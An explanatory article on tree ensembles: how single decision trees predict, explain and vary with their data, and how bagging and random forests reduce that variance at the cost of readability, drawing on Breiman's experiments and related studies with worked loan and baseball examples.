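# Bagging and boosting in tree ensembles: why many trees predict better than one and are harder to understand

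## How one decision tree predicts, explains and errs

Bagging and boosting are machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees into one model, called a tree ensemble, by averaging, summing or taking votes over their predictions. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a case's features, which are measured inputs such as income or age. In bagging, and in its best-known variant, the random forest, the trees learn separately from randomly resampled data. In boosting, trees are built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced bagging and random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Both sets of grades follow from how a single tree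 works.

### How a tree grows

*An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James et al., 2023) begins with a tree that predicts the salaries of baseball players. The first question is whether a player has spent fewer than 4.5 years in the major leagues. If so, the prediction is 5.11, the logarithm of a salary in thousands of dollars, or about $166,000. If not, the second question is whether he made fewer than 117.5 hits in the previous season. The prediction is 6.00 (about $403,000) if he did and 6.74 (about $846,000) if he didn't. These three end points are called leaves, and each holds the average log salary of the training players who reached it. In a tree that predicts a class instead of a number, each leaf holds the most common class among its training examples.

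The tree's questions come from the data. Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for learning a tree in 1963, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), and the standard methods since then have been greedy. They are greedy because finding the smallest tree that classifies a training set correctly is NP-complete, as the University of Toronto lecture *CSC 311* explains, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. The usual algorithm starts with all the cases together, tries every feature and cut point, and keeps the split that most reduces the error. It then does the same inside each of the two groups. It never accepts a worse split now for the sake of a better tree later, as the textbook chapter *Tree-Based Methods* explains. Growth stops when no split is possible or when the tree reaches a limit the user has set on depth or on the number of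 cases in a leaf. Without such a limit, a tree can end up with one leaf for every training case, and it will then probably do badly on new cases.

In a made-up example, twenty people took out loans and ten defaulted. The algorithm can split the borrowers only by whether they are under 35 and whether their income is low.

| Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35, low income | 7 | 0 |
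| Under 35, higher income | 2 | 3 |
| 35 or over, low income | 1 | 2 |
| 35 or over, higher income | 0 | 5 |

A default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0. The prediction for a group of *n* borrowers with *k* defaults is *k*/*n*, and the squared errors add up to *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*. (For two classes, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the Gini index, a common criterion for classification trees.) The sum for all twenty borrowers is 5. Splitting on age gives one group with 9 defaults in 12 and another with 1 in 8, which reduces the sum to 2.25 + 0.875 = 3.125. Splitting on income gives 8 in 10 and 2 in 10, for a sum of 3.2. The tree splits on age because its sum is slightly lower.

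Suppose the tree can have one more split. Splitting the younger group by income reduces the error by 1.05, while splitting the older group reduces it by only 0.21, so the tree splits the younger group. The finished tree has three leaves. It predicts "repay" for borrowers aged 35 or over (1 of 8 defaulted), "default" for those under 35 with a low income (all 7 defaulted), and "repay" for those under 35 with a higher income (2 of 5 defaulted).

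### A branch as an explanation

The path from the first question to one leaf is a branch, which can be written as an if-then rule such as "if the borrower is under 35 and has a low income, predict default." Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, set out the two properties that make such a rule a complete explanation: every possible case follows exactly one branch, and the conditions on that branch are sufficient for the prediction. Changing anything else about the borrower, such as occupation or address, does not change the prediction. The rule fully explains the model's prediction, but it does not explain why people default.

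The path to a leaf explains a prediction completely, but it may include conditions that the explanation doesn't need. The third leaf of the loan tree covers borrowers under 35 with a higher income. The age condition is unnecessary, because a borrower of 35 or over also gets "repay". Higher income alone is a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. The number of unneeded conditions in a branch can grow without limit. Izza and colleagues take a target that equals 1 whenever at least one of *m* yes-or-no features equals 1. Any tree that reproduces it exactly must have a branch that tests all *m* features and finds a 1 only at the last, although that 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. They also found unneeded conditions in between 55% and 75% of the branches in published "optimal sparse" trees, which other researchers had built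 to be as small as possible. In one tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a branch of five conditions needed only two. For a single tree this is a minor problem, since Izza and colleagues also give algorithms that remove the unneeded conditions in negligible time.

Understanding a tree can mean following one prediction, or it can mean knowing what the tree does across all cases, including where it treats people differently and which features matter where. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model simulatable if a person can think it through as a whole. A small tree is simulatable. As it grows, it becomes only decomposable, meaning that a person can still read each part but can no longer work through the whole tree mentally. A very large tree with complicated features is not even decomposable.

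As a tree grows, the whole model becomes hard to understand faster than a single prediction does. A tree with at most four conditions per case has up to 16 leaves, each of which is a rule, and a tree with at most ten has up to 1,024. Checking one loan decision in the larger tree means reading up to ten conditions, which is tedious but possible, while understanding the whole model means reading up to 1,024 rules. People also commonly read only part of a tree. Breiman once showed a large tree to a group of Colorado judges to explain what delayed criminal trials in the state. One split singled out "District N" for longer delays, and on his way out Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known all along that District N was dragging its feet.

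### Noise, bias and variance

How far should the judge have trusted that split? The answer depends on how much a tree owes to the particular sample behind it, and statisticians have a standard way to measure that. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and growing a tree on each. For a new case with features *x* and outcome *y*, let *f*(*x*) be the average outcome among all cases with those features, *f̂*(*x*) the prediction of one tree, and *f̄*(*x*) the average prediction over all the training sets. The expected squared error, in the decomposition that Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, takes as his starting point, is then

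$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias, squared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}
$$

Noise is the scatter of outcomes among cases with identical features, and no model using those features can remove it. Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over all the training sets that might have been drawn. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one of those training sets to another. The three add up because the error equals (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *f̂*), and when this sum is squared, the cross products average to zero. They do so because the first and last brackets each average to zero and the noise in the new case is independent of the training set.

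Suppose the true average is 10, and four equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 7, 9, 13 and 15. Their mean is 11, so the squared bias is 1, and their variance is 10. These add up to 11, which is also the average squared distance of the four predictions from 10. Almost all of the avoidable error here comes from which training set happened to be drawn, and averaging the four predictions would remove that part. Bagging tries to do this with only one training set.

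In classification, a prediction is simply right or wrong, so there is no average label from which to measure bias and variance. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, by Domingos, uses the most frequent prediction instead. Take a borrower who will certainly repay. If 70% of the training sets produce trees that predict "repay", the most frequent prediction is correct, so the bias is 0 and the error rate equals the variance, 0.3. If only 30% do, the most frequent prediction is wrong and the bias is 1. The variance is still 0.3, but it now lowers the error rate from 1 to 0.7, because with two classes any tree that departs from the wrong prediction must be right. Variance therefore adds to the error only where the most frequent prediction is correct, and reduces it otherwise. Domingos thinks this partly explains why learners as unstable as decision trees can classify so well.

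Heskes proved that only a restricted family of error measures can be split into a sum of noise, bias and variance. The family includes cross-entropy, a penalty on predicted probabilities, but not the count of right and wrong answers, so redefining bias and variance cannot restore the simple sum for that count. The difficulty comes from scoring hard labels, and a classifier that outputs probabilities can avoid it.

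Dietterich and Kong measured bias and variance directly in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. They invented problems with two features and known answers, drew 200 training sets of 200 cases each, and grew a tree on every set with C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program. They checked the trees at 22,801 points. A point counted as a bias error if more than half of the trees got it wrong, and variance was the average error count minus the number of bias errors.

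| Problem and setting | Average errors | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, sloping border | 536 | 297 | 239 |
| Two classes, exactly diagonal border | 821 | 177 | 644 |
| Six classes, sloping borders | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| The same, with pruned trees | 2,942 | 1,927 | 1,015 |
| The same, at least 25 cases per leaf | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Six classes, horizontal and vertical borders | 17 | 0 | 17 |

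Trees divide the plane with horizontal and vertical lines, which explains their easy success in the last row. It also explains much of the bias elsewhere, because a tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps. In the six-class rows, pruning, which cuts back leaves that rest on few cases and is the standard remedy for variance, hardly reduced the variance and increased the bias. Requiring 25 cases in every leaf removed most of the variance but made the model far worse. These are toy problems and the proportions will differ on real data, but they suggest that adjusting the size of a single tree is probably not enough.

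### Why small changes make a different tree

Dietterich and Kong think the variance most plausibly comes from the greedy procedure's dependence on its own first steps. The procedure must choose a single split at each step, and adding or removing one training case can change which split it chooses. Every later split divides the groups that the first one made, so a change at the top can alter the entire tree.

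The loan data are an example. Splitting by age first left an error of 3.125, only slightly lower than the 3.2 for income. If one defaulter under 35 with a higher income is removed, the age split leaves an error of 3.06 and the income split 2.49, so income becomes the first question. The second split then divides the low-income group by age. In the new tree, borrowers with a higher income get "repay" (1 in 9 defaulted), low-income borrowers under 35 get "default" (7 in 7), and low-income borrowers aged 35 or over get "repay" (1 in 3).

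The two trees predict the same class for all four kinds of borrower, but not always for the same reason. For an older borrower with a higher income, the first tree predicts "repay" based on age and the second based on income. The estimated risks also differ, with a young borrower with a higher income given a 40% chance of default by the first tree and 11% by the second. A lender who refuses anyone above 25% would refuse this borrower using the first tree and accept them using the second, because one other person was missing from the second tree's records.

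Breiman reported the same pattern from his own experiments. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Many different models fit the data about equally well, so a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Greedy search may therefore cause less of the instability than the abundance of near-equal trees, since a better search still has to choose one of them. In *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), trees from a method that searches more widely for a good overall structure were generally only slightly more stable than greedy trees.

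The size of the disturbance needed to change a tree's predictions varies a great deal. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) trained a decision tree on 6,115 deaths to predict one of five groups of causes from interviews with relatives. Leaving out one death and retraining changed the predicted cause for an average of 0.2% of test cases. Retraining on a bootstrap sample, a training set made by drawing cases at random, with replacement, from the original one, changed it for 31.7%. With thousands of cases, a single missing record rarely matters as it did among the twenty borrowers, but a new sample, such as one from another hospital or another year, matters very much.

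The structure of a tree can change even when its predictions hardly do. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) grew a tree on half of their training data about sarcoma, a kind of cancer, and then another on all of it, as a hospital might when more records came in. The first tree was four questions deep and used five features. The second was two deep and used two. A physician used to the first tree might reasonably ask why the other three features were gone. Bertsimas and Digalakis ask how interpretable a model can be if it changes this much when the data change a little.

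A branch describes exactly how its own tree makes a prediction, even if the tree is unstable, so a refused borrower can still check the refusal against it. But many other branches could explain the data equally well. The judge's conclusion about District N was a claim about the data, so it was safe only if trees grown on other samples of trials would also contain the split.

One response is to look for a single tree that changes less. Bertsimas and Digalakis grew large collections of trees and picked those closest in structure to the trees from an earlier batch of data. Across six medical data sets, choosing the most stable candidate instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% but lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This method gives up some accuracy to keep a single readable tree, whereas averaging many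 unstable trees gives up that readability to improve accuracy.

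## Bagging: averaging trees grown on resampled data

Averaging many unstable trees requires many training sets, but in practice there is only one. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) drew new training sets from the original one, a method he named bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating".

### From one training set to many trees

For a training set of *N* cases, the procedure runs as follows.

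1. Draw a bootstrap sample of *N* cases, as many as the original set holds.
2. Grow a tree on the bootstrap sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Breiman grew 25 trees when he was predicting numbers and 50 when he was predicting classes.
4. For a new case, average the trees' predictions if they are numbers. If they are classes, choose the class that most trees predict.

Because each case is put back before the next draw, a bootstrap sample includes some cases several times and leaves others out. The chance that a given case is not picked in one draw is 1 − 1/*N*, so the chance that it is not picked in any of the *N* draws is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For the twenty borrowers in the loan example this is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, and as *N* grows it approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.37. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct cases, and repeats fill the remaining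 places. A reader of an early version of Breiman's paper thought this was a considerable loss of data. Breiman tried bootstrap samples twice as large, which leave out only 14% of the cases, and accuracy did not improve.

A bootstrap sample of the twenty borrowers leaves out about seven of them. Leaving out just one changed the tree's first question, so the trees in a bagged ensemble will differ a good deal. For a young borrower with a higher income, the two loan trees predict risks of 40% and 11%, which average about 26%.

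Breiman used the original training set to decide how far to prune each tree. The usual practice now, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), is to grow deep trees and leave them unpruned. Deep trees have low bias and high variance, and averaging reduces the variance. Breiman (2001) noted in *Using Iterated Bagging to Debias Regressions* that averaging leaves the bias roughly unchanged. Bagging therefore does little to correct trees that are too simple for the problem. Because the trees do not depend on one another, separate computers can grow them at the same time.

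### The gain equals the disagreement

Suppose three trees predict 2, 4 and 9, and the true value is 6. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, with a mean of 9.67. The average prediction is 5, and its squared error is 1. The trees' squared distances from their average are 9, 1 and 16, with a mean of 8.67, which is the difference between 9.67 and 1.

The same relation holds for any set of predictions. Let *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*m*</sub> be the predictions, *q̄* their average and *y* the true value. Each error is the sum of two distances, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y* = (*q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*), and squaring it gives

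$$
(q_i-y)^2=(q_i-\bar q)^2+2(q_i-\bar q)(\bar q-y)+(\bar q-y)^2 .
$$

Now average over all the trees. The middle term vanishes, because distances from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

$$
\underbrace{(\bar q-y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}}=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i-y)^2}_{\text{average error of the members}}-\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i-\bar q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .
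$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for neural networks, but it holds for any kind of model. The gain from averaging equals the disagreement among the members. As Krogh and Vedelsby observe, a million identical models are no better than one. They also point out that the disagreement term does not include the true value, so one can measure disagreement on cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

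In the example, the gain is 8.67 whatever the true value is. If the true value were 9, the members' mean error would be 24.67 and the error of the average would be 16. The third tree would be exactly right, so the average would be a worse prediction than that tree's alone. The identity guarantees only that the average is at least as good as a typical member, which is still useful because nobody knows beforehand which tree will be right about which case.

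More disagreement among the trees doesn't necessarily make their average more accurate. Suppose the three predictions move apart to 0, 4 and 11. The disagreement rises from 8.67 to 20.67, but the members' mean error rises by the same amount, from 9.67 to 21.67, so the average is still 5 with an error of 1. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) argue against maximising disagreement for its own sake, because it has to be traded off against the members' errors. They add that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work. In this form it applies only to squared error and a plain average.

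The identity compares the average with its own members, which are trees grown on only 63% of the distinct cases. A single tree grown on all the cases will usually have somewhat lower error than a member of the ensemble. Bagging therefore improves on that single tree only if the disagreement among the members is larger than their extra error.

### Voting on a class

The identity does not apply when the trees vote, because there is no average to take. In Breiman's example, cases of a certain kind belong to class 1 with probability 0.9 and to class 2 with probability 0.1. If 60% of all possible training sets lead to a tree that predicts class 1 for these cases, and 40% to one that predicts class 2, a single tree is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote among many such trees chooses class 1 and is right with probability 0.90, the best any classifier can do. The vote reaches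 this accuracy even though the individual trees are poor, because they predict the more likely class more often than the other one.

If the shares are reversed, so that only 40% of the trees predict class 1, a single tree is right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The vote always chooses class 2, so its accuracy drops to 0.10. The majority outvotes the trees that avoided the common mistake, and the benefit of variance that Domingos described is lost. Wood and colleagues likewise found that when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the true labels. Averaging numbers cannot do this kind of damage, because the disagreement term in the identity is never negative.

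Both effects showed up when Dietterich and Kong combined 200 bagged trees on their six-class problem. The errors due to variance dropped by almost half, to 581, but those due to bias rose by 16%, to 2,067. The total fell by about 7%, to 2,648.

A bagged classifier can also average its trees' estimated class probabilities and predict the class with the highest average. Breiman tried this on all his classification problems and got virtually the same error rates as with voting. On simulated data with known probabilities, the averaged estimates were also closer to the truth than a single tree's, with a mean distance of 0.124 against 0.189.

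### Breiman's experiments

Breiman tested bagged classification trees on seven data sets of moderate size. In each of 100 rounds, he set aside a random tenth of the cases, grew a single tree and 50 bagged trees on the rest, and compared their errors on that tenth. The waveform data were simulated, so he generated 300 new training cases and a separate new test set in each round. He also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the class of the most similar training case, both alone and bagged with 100 bootstrap samples. The table gives the percentage of test cases each method got wrong.

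| Data set | One tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Heart | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 6.8 | not run | not run |

No classifier can get below about 14% error on the waveform data, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error. The gain on diabetes was small, and Breiman suspected that little avoidable error was left, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison got no lower than 22.3%. The heart figures are probably too good for both kinds of model. Before dividing the data, Breiman entered each of the 77 deaths nine times to balance the classes, so copies of the same patient's record could end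 up in both the training and test sets.

Breiman then tested bagging on four larger data sets from that earlier comparison. The error fell from 12.6% to 6.4% in recognising printed letters, from 14.8% to 10.3% on satellite images, from 6.2% to 5.0% on DNA sequences and from 0.062% to 0.014% on data about the space shuttle's radiators. Bagged trees had an average rank of 1.8 on these four problems, and the next best method had 6.3. Bagging also cut the squared error of trees that predict numbers, by 42% for Boston house prices, 21% for ozone levels in Los Angeles, and 46%, 29% and 40% on three simulated problems. Breiman remarked that bagging loses the simple structure of a single tree.

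Most of the gain came from the first few trees. The waveform error was 29.1% with one ordinary tree, 21.8% with 10 bagged trees, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100. Breiman called anything beyond 25 "love's labor lost". Longer runs in *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998) suggest that this was slightly too strict, since the error on the same problem fell from 19.8% with 50 trees to 19.2% with 250 before it stopped falling. Adding trees averages out the randomness of bootstrap sampling, but all the trees draw on the same few hundred cases and are therefore similar, which limits how much averaging can help.

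### Imitation training sets

Bagging had no effect on nearest-neighbour classifiers. A new case gets its class from its nearest training case, and about 63% of the bootstrap samples contain that training case. The vote can change only if at least half of the samples leave it out, and with 100 samples the chance of that is well under 1%.

Breiman argued that bagging doesn't improve nearest-neighbour classifiers because they are stable. They are stable when the training set is resampled, but much less so when it is replaced with a new one. On the six-class problem, Dietterich and Kong traced 1,697 of the method's 2,074 errors to variance. A vote over fresh training sets would have removed most of those errors, because each set would supply a different nearest neighbour. Bootstrap samples mostly supply the same neighbour again, and *Bags of Projected Nearest Neighbours* (2025) attributes bagging's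 failure to the strong correlation that results from this overlap. Because bootstrap samples contain only cases from the original training set, bagging can remove only the variance that resampling reproduces.

For trees, the imitation is decent but far from perfect. In his 1998 paper, Breiman used four artificial problems for which he could generate as many fresh training sets of 300 cases as he liked. He divided the error above the unavoidable minimum into bias, which is the error at points where the trees' most frequent prediction was not the most likely class, and variance, which is the error everywhere else. Each table entry is bias plus variance, in percentage points.

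| Problem | One tree | 50 bagged trees | Vote of trees from 100 fresh training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 1.7 + 14.1 | 1.4 + 5.3 | 2.9 + 0 |
| Twonorm | 0.1 + 19.6 | 0.1 + 5.0 | 0.4 + 0 |
| Threenorm | 1.4 + 20.9 | 1.3 + 8.6 | 2.6 + 0 |
| Ringnorm | 1.5 + 18.5 | 1.4 + 8.3 | 3.4 + 0 |

Bagging removed between 55% and 74% of the variance. Voting over fresh training sets removed all of it, by definition, but added a little bias. Bagging falls short partly because the bootstrap can only repeat cases already in the data. When Breiman instead drew new cases at random from close around the existing ones, bagging's total error fell further on all four problems, including from 7.4% to 5.5% on twonorm. He doubted that better imitations of fresh training sets could reduce the variance much more.

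Bagging only hurts a method that is already stable. One model fitted to the real data is already close to what an average over fresh training sets would give, and bagging replaces it with an average of models fitted to poorer, resampled data. Breiman demonstrated this in the 1996 paper with linear regression on simulated data with 60 cases and 30 features. A program added features to the regression one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most. Bagging generally helped when the model had only a few features, because small changes in the data determined which ones were chosen. Once nearly all 30 were included, there was little left to choose, and the bagged regressions predicted worse than the plain ones. This reversal occurred in all three versions of the simulation.

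In practice the harm tends to be slight. When Breiman bagged linear discriminant analysis, which fits a simple fixed model to each class, its error rate changed by at most 0.1 percentage points on three of four data sets and fell from 42.2% to 41.5% on the fourth. Bagging has little variance to remove here because the method makes the same kinds of errors when fitted to nearly any training set.

Averaging can also make a tree's predictions more stable under one kind of change to the training data but less stable under another. Edelhertz and colleagues averaged 500 trees, each grown on a random half of the cases in their cause-of-death data. Retraining on a bootstrap sample changed the averaged model's predictions for 12.5% of test cases, compared with 31.7% for the single tree. Retraining after removing one death record changed 1.3% of the averaged model's predictions, compared with 0.2%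 of the single tree's. They attribute the destabilising effect on stable classifiers to random variation from using a limited number of samples, which shrinks only slowly as the number grows. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, but they might matter to someone who retrains a model after every small correction to the data.

Stability may not fully explain why bagging improves prediction. Edelhertz and colleagues also describe an account by Yves Grandvalet in which bagging evens out the influence of the training cases. A case that strongly influences the model is missing from more than a third of the bootstrap samples, so it has less influence on the average. Such a case is usually an outlier, and the prediction improves. But if it is one of the few informative cases in its region, bagging weakens evidence the model needed.

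### Smoothing a tree's hard edges

Bagging suits trees unusually well because a tree's predictions jump at its split points. In the baseball tree, a player's predicted salary jumps at 4.5 years in the major leagues, but another sample of players might have put the jump at 4 or 5.5 years. The average of many such trees rises in small steps between those points instead of in one jump. In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) worked out how much this smoothing improves predictions.

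The simplest case is a rule that predicts 1 if an estimated threshold is at or below *x*, and 0 otherwise. The rule is least stable when *x* is exactly at the true threshold. In a large sample, the estimate is then equally likely to fall on either side of *x*, so the prediction is 0 or 1 with equal probability and its variance is 1/4. The bagged prediction is the share of bootstrap samples whose estimated threshold is at or below *x*. This share is near 1 if the original estimate was far below *x*, and near 0 if it was far above. When the estimate has a normal distribution and the bootstrap reproduces its scatter, the share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Both predictions average 1/2, so bagging cuts the variance to a third without adding bias. The benefit shrinks as *x* moves away from the true threshold, and disappears beyond about 2.3 standard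 deviations of the estimate.

The split in a real tree is harder to analyse because its position does not follow a normal distribution. Bühlmann and Yu proved that the unstable zone around it shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving its width takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Every split has such a zone, so a large tree is unstable in many places, and bagging can smooth each of them.

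They checked the theory on trees with a single split, fitted to noisy points along a sloping line. They measured squared distances from the average prediction of such trees, which leaves out the error that any one-split tree makes on a slope. Bagging reduced this figure from 0.076 to 0.033 with 100 training cases, and from 0.244 to 0.172 with 10. The smaller gain with 10 cases still matters because the lowest splits of a deep tree often have no more cases than that.

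Trees grown on a random half of the cases, drawn without replacement, did just as well, with 0.031 and 0.170. *Observations on Bagging* derives a general correspondence between sampling with and without replacement, in which half-samples drawn without replacement match ordinary bootstrap samples. Half-samples take less computing, which helps with very large data sets.

Smoothing also explains why some methods gain nothing from bagging. The mean of a data set has no jumps to smooth, and the average of its bootstrap means is just the mean. MARS, a regression method that joins straight lines at estimated points, is an intermediate case. Its predictions bend at those points but do not jump, and Bühlmann and Yu found almost no benefit from bagging it, in theory or on the Los Angeles ozone data. On those data, bagged trees did about as well as MARS alone.

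Resampling is one way to make trees differ, and another is to let each split choose from only a random few of the features. Le and Park (2026), in *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling*, grew forests of 200 trees with this restriction on splits. On 15 data sets, they compared forests grown on bootstrap samples with forests in which every tree was grown on all the cases. The bootstrap forests were more accurate on eight data sets and less accurate on seven, and the gap never exceeded 1.2 percentage points.

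## Random forests: making the trees less alike

Bagged trees share many of their mistakes, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that nearly all of them make. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) made the trees less alike by limiting which features each split could choose from.

### The variance that more trees cannot remove

Suppose that each tree's prediction for a given case has variance σ², and that the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ. If ρ is 1, the trees rise and fall together from one training set to the next, and if it is 0, their movements are unrelated. The variance of the average of *B* trees is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of trees, divided by *B*². Each of the *B* trees paired with itself contributes σ², and each of the *B*(*B* − 1) pairs of different trees contributes ρσ², which gives

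$$
\frac{B\sigma^2+B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.
$$

*Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024) takes this formula from a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. With σ² = 1, it gives the following variances.

| Number of trees | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.280 |
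| 100 | 0.505 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.2008 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Adding trees shrinks only the second term of the formula. The first term, ρσ², stays the same, so averaging three trees with a correlation of 0.2 gives a lower variance than averaging a million with a correlation of 0.5. Averaging many trees removes close to (1 − ρ)σ² of the variance, which is the trees' disagreement averaged over training sets.

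Lowering the correlation between trees can improve the forest even if each tree gets worse. If lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 doubled the variance of every tree, the average of 100 trees would have a variance of 0.416, still below the 0.505 at the higher correlation. However, averaging would not remove any bias that the change added, and the formula covers only variance.

### A few random features at each split

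A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, as bagging does, and leaves it unpruned. Before each split, the algorithm draws a few features at random and chooses the best split on one of them. Because each split gets a new draw, a feature left out at the top of a tree can still appear lower down. If every draw includes all the features, the method is bagging. A common default when predicting numbers is to draw a third of the features, according to Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*.

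If one feature gives the best first split, almost every bagged tree will start with it. If each split must instead choose from a random draw of a third of the features, that feature is missing from the first draw in about two-thirds of the trees, and those trees start with another. In the loan data, drawing one feature per split would make about half the trees split first on age and half on income. A split may therefore appear in a tree only because the feature for a better one was not drawn, so readers can learn less about the data from a single branch of a forest than from a branch of an ordinary tree.

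Breiman took the idea from Yali Amit and Donald Geman, who had searched random selections of geometric features to recognise handwritten characters. He tested it on several data sets he had already used for bagging. The table shows the percentage of cases misclassified in both sets of experiments. The forests had 100 trees and the bagged ensembles had 50.

| Data set | Ordinary tree | Bagged trees | Average tree in the forest | Forest |
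|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 36.9 | 20.6 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 24.2 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

The average tree in the forest was worse than an ordinary tree on all seven data sets, partly because it was unpruned and grown on a bootstrap sample. The forest still had a lower error than bagging on six of the seven. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since the forest and bagging results came from separate sets of runs, but on the letters data set the forest's error was almost 50% lower.

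### Strength and correlation

Breiman proved that a forest's error settles at a fixed value as the number of trees grows. Each tree is an independent draw from the same random procedure, so the share of trees voting for each class settles, as the share of heads does in a long run of coin tosses. Adding trees therefore does not cause overfitting, but it does not guarantee a low error either, because that fixed value depends on the trees.

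He then related that value to two properties of the trees. The margin for a given case is the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong one. The forest classifies the case correctly when the margin is positive. The strength *s* is the average margin over all cases. With two classes, trees that are right 75% of the time have a strength of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

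A forest can be wrong about a case only if its margin is at least *s* below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a deviation that large is at most the variance of the margin divided by *s*². Breiman showed that this variance is at most ρ(1 − *s*²), so

$$
\text{forest error}\le\frac{\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.
$$

Here ρ measures how much two trees tend to be right and wrong about the same cases. The ρ in the variance formula is slightly different because it compares predictions for one case across training sets. With *s* = 0.5, the bound is 0.6 if ρ = 0.2 and 0.3 if ρ = 0.1. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used the ratio ρ/*s*² as a guide, where lower is better.

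When the trees predict numbers, the result is simpler. If the trees' predictions are right on average over all cases, the forest's squared error is at most ρ times the average squared error of its trees, where ρ is now the correlation between their residuals (observed values minus predictions). This bound can be very close to the forest's error. For Boston house prices, the trees' average squared error was 26.3 and the correlation was 0.45, so the bound was 11.8. Breiman's estimate of the forest's error from the training data was 11.6.

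That estimate is an out-of-bag error, which a forest provides without a separate test set. A given training case is missing from the bootstrap samples of more than a third of the trees. Those trees alone are used to predict the case, and the out-of-bag error is the error of these predictions over all the training cases. Breiman cites earlier experiments in which it was as accurate as the error on a test set the size of the training set. It tends to be too high in a small forest, because only about a third of the trees contribute to each prediction. On the Boston data, with 100 trees, the error on held-out cases was 10.2. Strength and correlation can be estimated from the same left-out cases, and Breiman also used them to measure the importance of features.

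### How many features to draw

Breiman used these estimates to see what happens as the draws get larger. His sonar data had 208 cases and 60 features. He varied the number of features drawn at each split from 1 to 50, grew 100 trees for each number, and repeated everything 80 times with a different random tenth of the cases held out. Strength stopped rising at about four features, but correlation kept rising, so larger draws made the trees more alike without making them better. The error fell slightly until the draws contained between four and eight features, and then gradually increased.

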